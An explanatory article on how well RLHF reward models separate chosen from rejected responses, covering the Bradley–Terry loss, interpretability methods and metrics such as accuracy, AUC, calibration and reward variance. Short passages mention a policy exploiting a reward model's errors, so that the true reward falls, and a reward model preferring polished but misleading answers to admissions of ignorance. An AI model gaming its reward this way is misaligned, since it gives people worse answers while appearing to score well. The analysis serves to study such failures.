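# How well reward models separate preferred from rejected responses, and what this means for interpreting them

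## What a reward model is and what it learns from comparisons

A reward model, which some researchers call a preference model, is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the reward. It learns from comparisons on many prompts, in each of which a rater read two responses and picked the better one. Training pushes the reward for the picked response above the reward for the other. Developers of language models then use the reward as a stand-in for the rater, who could not read every response that a training run produces.

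The technique is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook still under revision in November 2026, describes RLHF as one part of today's post-training, the stage in which developers turn a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. The other parts are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Reward models matter most for qualities a program can't check, such as style and tone, which people recognise more easily than they can specify.

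### Preference pairs and the reward head

Summaries of Reddit posts were an early test of the method on language. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected 64,832 comparisons. In one post, a young man nervous about a first date at the beach asks for tips. One machine-written summary mentions that he met the girl a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another mentions that this is his first date ever and that the two will cycle there. A labeler would pick the summary that better conveys the post to someone who cannot read it. The result is a preference pair, consisting of a prompt x, a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r. The label records only the labeler's choice, so a chosen response may still be poor if the alternative was worse, and a narrow preference looks the same in the data as a strong one.

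Ranking several responses to a prompt produces many pairs at once. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and when the team shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. The team therefore processed all the pairs from each prompt together.

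The network starts out as an ordinary language model. At every position in a text, such a model computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state (4,096 numbers in a typical model with eight billion parameters). Its last layer turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine which word is likely to come next. To make a reward model, developers remove that last layer and put a much smaller one in its place, a linear head with a single output. The head multiplies the hidden state h at the final token by a vector of weights w and adds a constant b:

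r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Training on the comparisons then adjusts the new head and, usually, all the layers beneath it. This method has hardly changed since 2020, though the networks have grown. For its reward model, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) puts a linear head on the last hidden layer of Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a language model with 72 billion parameters. *OR Else* (2026) uses a much smaller model, with one billion parameters, and freezes it, training only a small head on 8,000 pairs.

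Once trained, the reward model scores answers that the language model under training (the policy) writes to prompts, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, partly to keep the policy from producing text unlike the reward model's training data. Developers also use rewards more simply, to pick the best of several answers or to filter a dataset.

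### The Bradley–Terry model and its loss

To train on comparisons one needs a rule that connects two scores with one choice. Almost everyone uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a hidden score and that the chance of winning a comparison depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(Δ), where Δ = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

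The difference Δ is the reward gap, and the sigmoid function σ converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that a rater picks the chosen response, so each extra unit multiplies those odds by e, about 2.72.

Training looks for the weights that make the raters' actual choices most probable. This is the same as minimising, on average over all pairs, the loss

loss = −log σ(Δ) = log(1 + e^(−Δ))

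*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Three values show how it behaves:

| Reward gap Δ | Probability given to the rater's choice | Loss | Fall in loss per small unit of added gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.27 | log(1 + e) = 1.313 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | log 2 = 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | log(1 + e^(−2)) = 0.127 | 0.12 |

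A network that gives both responses the same score has a loss of 0.693 on every pair, so an average loss near that figure means the network has improved little on a coin toss. One pair ranked wrongly by a single unit adds about as much to the total loss as ten pairs ranked correctly by two. The last column gives the size of the loss's slope, 1 − σ(Δ), which determines how strongly each pair affects the weights during training. Wrongly ranked pairs have the most effect, while pairs ranked correctly by a wide margin have barely any.

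The meaning of a trained model's reward depends on where the comparison pairs came from. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that the fit recovers the raters' choice probabilities if these have the Bradley–Terry form and the network is flexible enough to express them. Otherwise, it gives the nearest set of probabilities with that form. They also show that if chosen and rejected responses come independently from two separate distributions, p₊ and p₋, a reward that fits is log(p₊ / p₋). A response that is ten times as common among the chosen as among the rejected then gets a reward of log 10, about 2.3, whatever the reason for the imbalance.

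Some preferences can't be represented by a single score. Suppose raters favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each time with 73% of the votes, which is a log-odds of 1. Matching these votes would take three reward gaps of 1, but reward gaps around a loop must add up to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a theoretical study of what comparisons reveal about hurried raters, shows that a single score can reproduce the choices if and only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop. If all three comparisons are equally common, the best fit gives A, B and C the same reward, so the gap is zero on every pair, even though raters clearly favoured one response in each. A small gap can therefore come from the comparisons themselves rather than from a weak network.

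A reward model can fit a rater's comparisons well and still learn a poor standard. The same study notes that a habitual liking for familiar formats or concise answers passes the loop test. Bradley–Terry training will encode the habit faithfully, and the resulting reward will reverse the rater's considered judgment wherever the habit outweighs the quality differences the rater noticed.

### Why a single reward has no absolute meaning

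The reward enters the loss only through the gap, and this has a consequence that is easy to forget when one looks at individual scores. Take any function c(x) that depends on the prompt alone, and define a second reward r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x). Its gap on any pair is

[r(x, y_c) + c(x)] − [r(x, y_r) + c(x)] = r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) = Δ

The constant cancels, so both rewards give every pair the same probability and the same loss. They therefore can't be distinguished by any number of comparisons between responses to the same prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the same for rankings of more than two responses, and shows that both rewards lead to the same optimal policy in reinforcement learning with the usual penalty for drift.

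Suppose a reward model scores the preferred and rejected responses to one prompt 3 and 1, and those to another prompt −4 and −6. Both pairs differ by 2, so both have a loss of 0.127. The training gives no reason to think that the response scored −4 is worse than the one scored 1, or that zero separates good responses from bad ones. Developers who want zero to have a meaning have to set it themselves. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their rewards so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with demonstrations that their labelers had written.

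The offset shared by all of a prompt's rewards matters when comparing scores across prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) took 378 prompts with four responses each, which people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and kept the 30% of responses with the highest rewards. They then repeated the selection after subtracting from each reward the average reward of other, separately generated responses to the same prompt. This did not change the rankings within any prompt, but the average helpfulness of the kept responses fell by between 0.07 and 0.33 points for all six open reward models in their main analysis, including the three trained only on pairs. So the offsets carry some information about which prompts have good responses, although the loss does not constrain them.

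This matters for interpreting a reward. Part of the network may respond to the prompt and raise the rewards of both responses by five points. It will look very important in a study of single rewards, but it contributes nothing to the preference between the two responses.

### Features, and ways of testing what they do

To find out which properties of a response produce its reward, researchers look at the network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing a text. Many individual neurons, each of which is one entry in a layer's list of activations, have no single clear meaning. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

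A feature is a direction in activation space that is meant to represent one concept, such as "the response apologises". Each feature is a weighted combination of many neurons, and a layer can hold more features than it has neurons. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports splitting a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. The case for analysing features instead of neurons is weaker than it once looked, because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with the neurons in its feed-forward layers as with learned features.

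The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network with two layers that researchers train on the activations of the large one. The first layer, the encoder, turns an activation vector a into a much longer list of feature strengths f. The second, the decoder, rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one for each feature. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes for Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, training minimises the error of the reconstruction plus a penalty on the feature strengths:

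‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the feature strengths)

Here â is the rebuilt vector and λ sets the weight of the penalty, which drives most strengths to zero. For a reply that apologises and then shows code, the result might be 2.0 times an "apology" direction plus 0.7 times a "code" direction plus a few others, with thousands of features at zero. People name the features afterwards by reading the texts on which each one is active.

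Attribution estimates, without changing the computation, how much a part of the network contributes to the reward. Nadaf (2026) points out in *reward-lens*, a software library for interpreting reward models, that the linear head makes this easy. The final hidden state is the sum of what the layers have added, so the reward is also a sum, with one term for each addition. If the apology feature has strength 2.0, and multiplying its direction by the head's weights gives 0.5, its attribution is 1.0.

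In an ablation, the researcher removes the part and runs the network again. Setting the apology feature to zero might lower the reward from 3.0 to 2.4. This effect of 0.6 is smaller than the 1.0 that attribution gave, because later layers respond to the change and partly make up for it. Zero is also a somewhat arbitrary replacement. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider the average activation over a dataset slightly more principled.

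Activation patching replaces the activity of one part of a model on one text with that part's activity on another text. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves one layer's output, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" and replaces that layer's output with the saved one. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the layer carries information about which landmark the text names. For a reward model, each preference pair supplies the two texts. If the chosen response scores 3.0 and the rejected one 1.0, and replacing one layer's activity on the chosen response with its activity on the rejected one lowers the reward to 1.5, that layer's activity accounts for three quarters of the gap in this test.

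All these methods take the reward as given and trace where it comes from, without involving the raters. In *Interpreting preference models w sparse autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann found features with large effects on a model's reward, but they say the model does not separate chosen from rejected responses very well. A feature can have a real effect on the reward and still have little to do with why raters preferred one response to another.

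## How separation is measured

To measure separation, researchers run a reward model on a set of preference pairs, compute the reward gap of each pair and summarise the gaps in a single number. There are many ways to summarise them, and a model can do well by one measure and badly by another.

### Accuracy, mean gap and standardised gap

Pairwise accuracy, the most common measure, is the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher reward. It depends only on the sign of the gap between the two rewards, so multiplying all rewards by ten, or adding a different constant for each prompt, leaves it unchanged. This allows comparison of reward models with different reward scales, but its weakness is that a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a gap of 10. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) computed accuracy on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website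 where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, and left out ties.

The mean reward gap depends on the size of each gap, but its units have no fixed meaning. The Bradley–Terry loss on a pair falls as a positive gap grows, so once a network ranks all its training pairs correctly, doubling every reward lowers the loss further. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves the same for two related losses. Longer training or weaker regularisation can therefore raise the mean gap without changing any rankings.

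Dividing the mean gap by the standard deviation of the gaps removes the units. The result is the standardised gap:

d = mean(Δ) / SD(Δ)

If the gaps are normally distributed, pairwise accuracy is Φ(d), the share of a standard normal distribution below d. The table shows three reward models with the same mean gap but different spreads. Its last two columns give measures discussed later.

| Mean gap | SD of gaps | Standardised gap | Pairwise accuracy | Log loss | Average size of the gap on wrongly ranked pairs |
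|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 84% | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 69% | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 60% | 1.30 | 2.85 |

A mean gap of 1 can come from a fairly good reward model or from one that does little better than guessing. The preference model that Riggs and Brinkmann examined has a mean gap of 1.04, which on its own would fit any of the three rows.

The standardised gap can also mislead, because real gaps may not follow a normal distribution. Suppose 40 of 100 pairs have a gap of 4 and the other 60 have a gap of −0.5. The mean gap is 1.3 and the standard deviation is 2.2, so the standardised gap is 0.59. If the gaps were normally distributed, accuracy would be 72%. The large positive gaps keep the mean above zero, but the actual accuracy is only 40%, which is worse than guessing.

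### Comparing within a prompt and across prompts

Another measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly picked good response has a higher reward than a randomly picked bad one, and guessing gives 0.5. Unlike pairwise accuracy, AUC is usually calculated by pooling all responses, so the good and bad responses mostly come from different prompts. The offset that all rewards for a prompt share then doesn't cancel as it does in the reward gap between two responses to the same prompt.

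Prompt offsets can make pooled AUC much lower than pairwise accuracy. Suppose the reward gap is 1 on every pair, and the prompts' offsets follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 5. Pairwise accuracy is 100%. But if a chosen and a rejected response come from different prompts, their rewards differ by 1 plus the difference between the two offsets, which has a standard deviation of 5 × √2, or about 7.07. The chosen response then has the higher reward with probability Φ(1 / 7.07), or about 0.56. A reader who saw only this pooled AUC would conclude that the model can hardly tell good responses from bad ones.

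The pooled figure can also overstate how well a model ranks the two responses within each pair. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses in three pairs score 1 and 1.1, 2 and 2.1, and 3 and −5. The model ranks only the last pair correctly, so its accuracy is one third. But when every chosen response is compared with every rejected one, the chosen response scores higher in six of the nine pairings, so the pooled AUC is 0.67.

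The right version depends on the use. Filtering a dataset by keeping every response above a fixed reward compares responses across prompts, so the offsets matter, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's selection experiment showed. We need to compare responses to the same prompt to learn why the model prefers one to another. Frick and colleagues compute an AUC that comes close to this. For each prompt, they collected 32 responses that a program could mark as right or wrong, and rescaled their rewards to run from 0 to 1 before pooling them across prompts. With only two responses per prompt, this rescaling makes the AUC equal to pairwise accuracy.

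The same mistake is possible with standard deviations. In the example with a constant gap of 1, the rewards have a standard deviation of about 5, while the gaps have a standard deviation of zero. Dividing the mean gap by the standard deviation of all rewards gives about 0.2, which suggests weak separation even though the model ranks every pair correctly.

### Picking the best of several responses

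A reward model used to pick one answer out of many needs to give the highest reward to a good answer. *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), tests this on most of its 1,865 prompts by offering one correct response and three incorrect ones. The model passes a prompt if it gives the correct response the highest reward, and random guessing would pass 25% of these prompts.

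A model's score on such a test is lower than its pairwise accuracy because the correct response has to get a higher reward than three incorrect ones instead of one. If the rewards of correct and incorrect responses are normally distributed with equal spread, a model with 80% pairwise accuracy would score about 61% on a best-of-four test, with the same separation between correct and incorrect responses.

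Malik and colleagues checked whether the benchmark predicts how well reward models perform in actual use. They had a language model write 16 answers to each question from seven standard tests, used each of 113 reward models to pick the best answer, and graded the picks. The models' average grades correlated with their benchmark scores at 0.87.

A fixed N doesn't show how results change as the pool of answers grows, so Frick and colleagues plot the average correctness of the picked answer for every pool size from 1 to 32. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct answer, but also more likely to contain a bad one that the reward model overrates. On a set of programming problems, many of the reward models picked worse answers once the pool became large. Reporting only the highest point of the curve would hide this decline.

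### Log loss and calibration

Log loss is the average Bradley–Terry loss on new pairs. In the table above, the model whose gaps have a standard deviation of 4 ranks 60% of the pairs correctly but has a log loss of 1.30, nearly twice the 0.693 it would get by giving each response a 50% chance of being preferred. The loss is this high because a wrongly ranked pair with a large gap adds roughly the size of that gap to the total. Dividing all of this model's rewards by eight would leave the rankings unchanged and lower the loss to 0.66.

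Log loss thus depends on both how well the model orders responses and whether its gaps are the right size, which is called calibration. A reward model is calibrated if the favoured response wins as often as the gap implies, for instance in 88% of pairs with a gap of 2. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that estimating the probability that a single response is correct requires fitting an extra conversion step.

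The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, define it by sorting predictions into bins according to the predicted probability:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |f_b − p_b|

Here n is the number of predictions, n_b the number in bin b, p_b their average predicted probability and f_b the share that came true. If the chosen response in a preference pair always comes first, the prediction "the first response wins" always comes true, so f_b is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating how uncertain a reward is, avoids this by entering every pair twice, once in each order. Suppose a model's rewards for the two responses differ by 2 in each of 100 pairs, and it ranks 70 pairs correctly. Its predictions of 88% come true 70% of the time and its predictions of 12% come true 30% of the time, so the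 calibration error is 0.18.

The three models in the table each have a mean gap of 1. If a model's gaps have a standard deviation of s, the share of pairs with a gap of size t that it ranks correctly is σ(2t / s²). A gap of size 2 should correspond to 88% accuracy, but the actual figure is 98% for the model with a standard deviation of 1, whose gaps are too small, 73% for the second model and 56% for the third. The third model's gaps are eight times too large, which is why dividing them by eight fixes its log loss.

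Thies and colleagues measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2 by converting the rewards of the four responses into the probability that each is the best. Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. The link was strongest on safety and on detecting off-topic answers, and weakest on mathematics and on precise instructions. They suggest this may be because a small slip in mathematics makes the whole answer wrong, so a model's confidence tracks correctness less closely. The link is also imperfect because a model can be perfectly calibrated without separating responses at all. If it gives every response the same reward, it predicts 50% for every pair, and exactly half of these predictions come true because each pair counts in both orders.

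### How large the errors are

Calibration error averages over all pairs, so it can hide a few confident mistakes. A more direct measure takes only the wrongly ranked pairs and calculates how much higher the rejected response scored. Afsharrad and colleagues call this difference the error margin and use it to compare two reward models built on the same eight-billion-parameter language model. Both were trained on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which raters also marked how strongly they preferred one response. One model used the plain Bradley–Terry loss, which ignores preference strength. The other used an ordinal loss, which learns thresholds for the gap between the two scores, so that a larger gap should correspond to a stronger preference.

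On RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, the plain model misranked 433 pairs and the ordinal model misranked 282. The ordinal model's errors were also smaller, with a mean margin of 0.501 instead of 3.827 and a maximum of about 2.5 instead of about 20. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that its remaining errors are mostly narrow misrankings of ambiguous pairs. They consider this important for training a policy, because a reward that is wrong by a large margin can push the policy far in the wrong direction.

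The drop in the number of errors is solid evidence because it doesn't depend on units, but the drop in their size is harder to interpret. The ordinal method includes a penalty that keeps the thresholds small, and the paper shows that this penalty also holds down the rewards. The plain loss has no such penalty, so the two sets of margins may be in different units. There is some reason to suspect this, because the largest margin is about five times the mean margin in both models, as it would be if one set of rewards were a scaled-down copy of the other. Dividing each model's margins by the standard deviation of its own gaps would show how much of the improvement is real.

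### Differences between equally good responses

All the measures so far depend on one response in a pair being better. Many prompts have several equally good answers, and a reward model can go wrong by strongly preferring one of them. The "Ties" part of RewardBench 2 consists of 102 such prompts. In one, the task is to name a colour of the rainbow, which has seven correct answers and any number of incorrect ones.

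The score for this part combines two tests. A reward model passes the accuracy test on a prompt if every correct answer gets a higher reward than every incorrect one. It passes the margin test if the lowest reward for a correct answer exceeds the highest reward for an incorrect one by more than the spread among the correct answers' rewards. The final score is 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × margin. Suppose the correct answers "red" and "green" score 5 and 4, and the incorrect answer "brown" scores 2. The correct answers differ by 1 and the lower of them is 2 above "brown", so the model passes both tests. If "red" scored 8 instead, the correct answers would differ by 4, and the model would pass only the accuracy test.

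Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, object that this score forgives large differences between equal answers as long as the distance to the incorrect answers is larger still. Reinforcement learning algorithms compare each reward with the average for the prompt, so even a forgiven difference teaches the policy to favour one correct answer over another. They propose two separate measures, each with a tolerance ε below which a difference counts as a tie. Write u for the true quality of a response and a and b for two responses to the same prompt:

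discriminative ability = P( r(a) > r(b) + ε, given u(a) > u(b) )

specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given u(a) = u(b) )

One example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Skywork V1, a leading reward model, gives a reward of −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It gives −18.8 to Jack Sock, who won nothing that year. With a tolerance of 3, the model's discriminative ability on this prompt is 83% and its specificity is 25%.

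A model whose rewards vary continuously will probably have low specificity, even if it ranks responses perfectly. Suppose that quality comes in distinct levels and that each reward equals the response's level plus some noise, always smaller than half the distance between levels. Every better response then scores above every worse one, but two equally good responses still get different rewards because their noise differs. If the noise is uniform and the tolerance is a tenth of the distance between levels, specificity is only 19%. A larger tolerance raises specificity but begins to turn real differences into ties. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that in this setting the average of the two measures can never exceed 5/6.

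On the Ties prompts, with a tolerance of 10% of each prompt's spread in rewards, four well-known reward models had a discriminative ability of 93% to 99% and a specificity of 35% to 45%. They rarely scored a wrong answer above a right one, but they scored most pairs of right answers as unequal.

The proposed remedy replaces the rewards with a few discrete levels. The method runs the reward model four times on each response, randomly switching off 2% of its activity, and uses the spread of the results as the reward's uncertainty. It then puts responses on the same level if their rewards are probably close together. This raised the GRM model's specificity from 41% to 79% but lowered its discriminative ability from 97% to 83%. The changes were smaller for Skywork V1, whose specificity rose from 42% to 53% and discriminative ability fell from 99% to 97%. The official Ties score fell for all four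 models because the method sometimes puts a right and a wrong answer on the same level.

Training a policy on the rewards is the better test. Viswanathan and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with raw and with discrete rewards in 24 settings, with three runs each. The discrete rewards did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 settings and about equally well in the other 14. In one of those 14, a run collapsed and lowered the average mathematics score from 51.6 to 33.4, so using discrete rewards carries some risk.

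### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

If the differences between equal responses do harm, one might want gaps to be small. There is a cost to that as well, which Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, worked out. Their central quantity is the reward variance, the variance of the rewards that a policy's own answers to a prompt receive. It has a simple connection to reward gaps:

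Var(r) = ½ · E[ (r(y) − r(y′))² ]

Here y and y′ are two answers sampled independently from the policy. Reward variance is half the average squared difference between their rewards. Accuracy depends on how the rewards rank the answers, while variance depends on how far apart the rewards are, so one can be high while the other is low.

Low variance slows down training because of how a policy learns. In the simplest case, where each possible answer y has its own adjustable score, policy gradient training changes that score at a rate of

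π(y) · ( r(y) − average reward )

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y. If all the likely answers have nearly the same reward, the bracket is close to zero for each of them. An unlikely answer may have a much higher reward, but its small probability cancels the effect. Nothing moves much, even if the reward model ranks all the answers perfectly.

Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to Var(r)^(−1/3), so a thousandfold drop in reward variance makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound holds for both the reward used in training and the true reward it is meant to approximate. A second theorem shows that training can take arbitrarily long with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly but gives nearly the same reward to all answers the policy is likely to write. The policy improves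 quickly, however, with a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives one good answer a much higher reward than the rest. A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, because the same reward model can give very different rewards to one policy's likely answers and similar rewards to another's.

Testing the theory required reward models that differed in accuracy and variance, and a true reward to check them against. An existing reward model, ArmoRM, supplied the true reward in place of human raters. The researchers relabelled 80% of the UltraFeedback preference dataset with ArmoRM's judgments and trained five reward models, which differed in the share of prompts for which the training pairs were the policy's own answers rather than answers from the dataset. A sixth reward model was ArmoRM itself with its rewards compressed but kept in the same order,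 which gave it perfect accuracy and low variance. They put all rewards on a common scale so that low variance could not simply reflect small units. The policy was Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, which they trained three times with each reward model.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own answers | Accuracy on the dataset's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% own answers in training | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
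| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on the true reward. After one pass, reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the increase in the reward used for training and 0.83 with the increase in the true reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the increase in the true reward, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own answers and −0.51 on the dataset's. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor of that increase, with a correlation of 0.94.

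These correlations come from very few reward models, one of which was designed to break the link between accuracy and separation. Razin and colleagues note that the correlation for accuracy need not be negative in other collections of reward models. Accuracy also matters more in longer training. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall, because the policy has begun to exploit the model's errors. In a further experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance for every policy produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise correspondingly.

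Other ways of using a reward model don't depend on variance. For picking the best of N answers, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, however small its gaps. This also explains why Frick and colleagues judged accuracy more favourably. They trained a policy with each of nine reward models, collected 12,190 human votes on the results, and found that pairwise accuracy on human preferences was the best predictor of success. They trained with direct preference optimization, in which the reward model only selects a better and a worse answer, so the size of the gap between the two doesn't affect training.

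Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that accuracy is a flawed measure for policy gradient training because it treats all ranking errors as equally harmful. If the reward model scores a rejected response above the chosen one but below the average reward of the policy's responses, training won't make the rejected response more likely, so the error does little harm. An error can even help by giving a low reward to a mediocre response that the policy would otherwise get stuck on. They therefore define a harm-aware accuracy that doesn't penalize errors below the policy's average. Across 13 reward models and four policies, it usually predicted the rise in the true reward better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

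To reconcile the findings on variance with their own, Viswanathan and colleagues suggest that variance between answers of different quality helps the policy learn, while variance between equally good answers leads it to learn irrelevant differences. Neither the total variance nor a mean gap distinguishes the two.

### What a study should report

A study that makes claims about a reward model's preferences should measure separation on pairs the model did not see in training, because results on training pairs can be much better. When Afsharrad and colleagues trained an ordinal model to predict how strongly raters preferred a response, on a seven-level scale, it predicted the exact level for 60% of the training pairs and 30% of new ones. Separation also depends on who wrote the responses. The reward model in the fifth row of the table above has an accuracy of 76% on the dataset's answers and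 59% on the policy's own, so either figure alone is misleading.

The accuracy needs a confidence interval. For an accuracy A on n independent pairs, the 95% interval is approximately

A ± 1.96 · √( A(1 − A) / n )

An accuracy of 60% on 200 pairs has a 95% confidence interval from 53% to 67%, so the true accuracy could be barely better than guessing. With 2,000 pairs, the interval narrows to between 58% and 62%. Small benchmark categories have the same problem. RewardBench 2 has 160 prompts for precise instructions, so a score of 50% there is uncertain by almost 8 points in each direction. Pairs from the same prompt, such as those from Ouyang and colleagues' rankings, are not independent, so the interval should be calculated by resampling whole prompts.

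Any report of an average gap should also show how the gaps are distributed. A histogram is best, but the median and a few percentiles are enough to show whether a few pairs produce most of the mean gap, as in the example where 60 of 100 pairs were wrong. The report should also include the standard deviation, because readers need it to compare the gaps with those of another model and to judge whether an effect of 0.5 on the reward is large.

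To measure accuracy by gap size, a researcher sorts the pairs by the absolute size of their gap, divides them into, say, five equal groups and reports the accuracy in each. Two models with an overall accuracy of 69% can have very different results within these groups. For the second model in the first table, accuracy is 56% for gaps of size 0.5 and 88% for gaps of size 4, so a large gap is good evidence that the model agrees with the rater. Another model might be right 69% of the time in every group. Its largest gaps, which most affect any average over pairs, would then have the wrong sign as often as its smallest.

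## How accurate reward models are and how accurate they could be

Since 2020, reward models have typically matched human raters' choices on 60% to 75% of pairs. Among pairs where one response is demonstrably wrong, the best models are more than 90% accurate on some kinds and little better than chance on others. A figure like 70% is hard to interpret without knowing how often raters agree with each other and where the pairs came from.

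### Accuracy on human choices

The first large reward models were already about as accurate as a single rater. Stiennon and colleagues trained their labelers and gave them regular feedback, yet two labelers who compared the same summaries agreed only 72% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. On one set of summary pairs, the larger reward model (6.7 billion parameters) matched a labeler's choice 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than two labelers matched each other (68.6%). Doubling the number of comparisons added only about 1.1 points of accuracy, and doubling the size of the model added about 1.8.

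The InstructGPT reward models had similar results. Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of the left-out group with 69.6%, so most of what the models learned applied across labelers. The labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second team, which produced no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time, so agreement depends partly on who is labeling.

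Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) reports accuracy in more detail because its raters also marked how much better the chosen response was. Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons and trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The table shows each model's accuracy on its own test set.

| Rater's judgment of the chosen response | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
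| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| All pairs | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Meta's overall figures are lower than OpenAI's, although Meta had far more data. The mix of pairs explains much of this difference. If the four kinds of pairs were equally common, the safety model would be 73% accurate instead of 64.5%, so close pairs must make up most of its test set. Raters also agreed less on close pairs. A model with an overall accuracy of 64.5% can therefore be almost always right when the difference between responses is large.

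### The HH-RLHF dataset

Much research on reward models uses HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public "helpful and harmless" dataset. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how it was collected. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn, producing about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. For harmlessness, the workers tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one, so the response they picked is the rejected one in training.

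The labels are inconsistent, partly because Anthropic let workers follow their own ideas of what is helpful or harmful, hoping that variety would make up for the lack of strict checking. It selected workers by how well they wrote, without testing whether they agreed with anyone. When the researchers later labeled some of the same pairs, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, which they call poor compared with OpenAI's two projects. The researchers had not expected workers to check facts, and the workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. The dataset leaves out comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference, which probably removes some choices that were almost random.

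Asking raters for one overall judgment adds disagreement. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters who gave a single overall preference agreed 61.7% of the time. Raters who judged helpfulness and safety separately agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety. Some of the disagreement about overall quality therefore comes from raters weighing helpfulness and safety differently, which also matters when interpreting a reward model trained on both.

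Reward models can still learn a lot from such labels. Bai and colleagues evaluated theirs on a separate set of comparisons written to test helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The model was right on 86% of them, while people averaged 75%. It was confidently wrong on three, each time preferring a polished but subtly misleading response to an admission of ignorance.

### Benchmarks with checked answers

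Because raters disagree, researchers have built benchmarks from pairs of responses where one is verifiably better. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which has 2,985 such pairs in four sections. In principle, a good reward model should get every pair right, while random guessing would get about 50% right.

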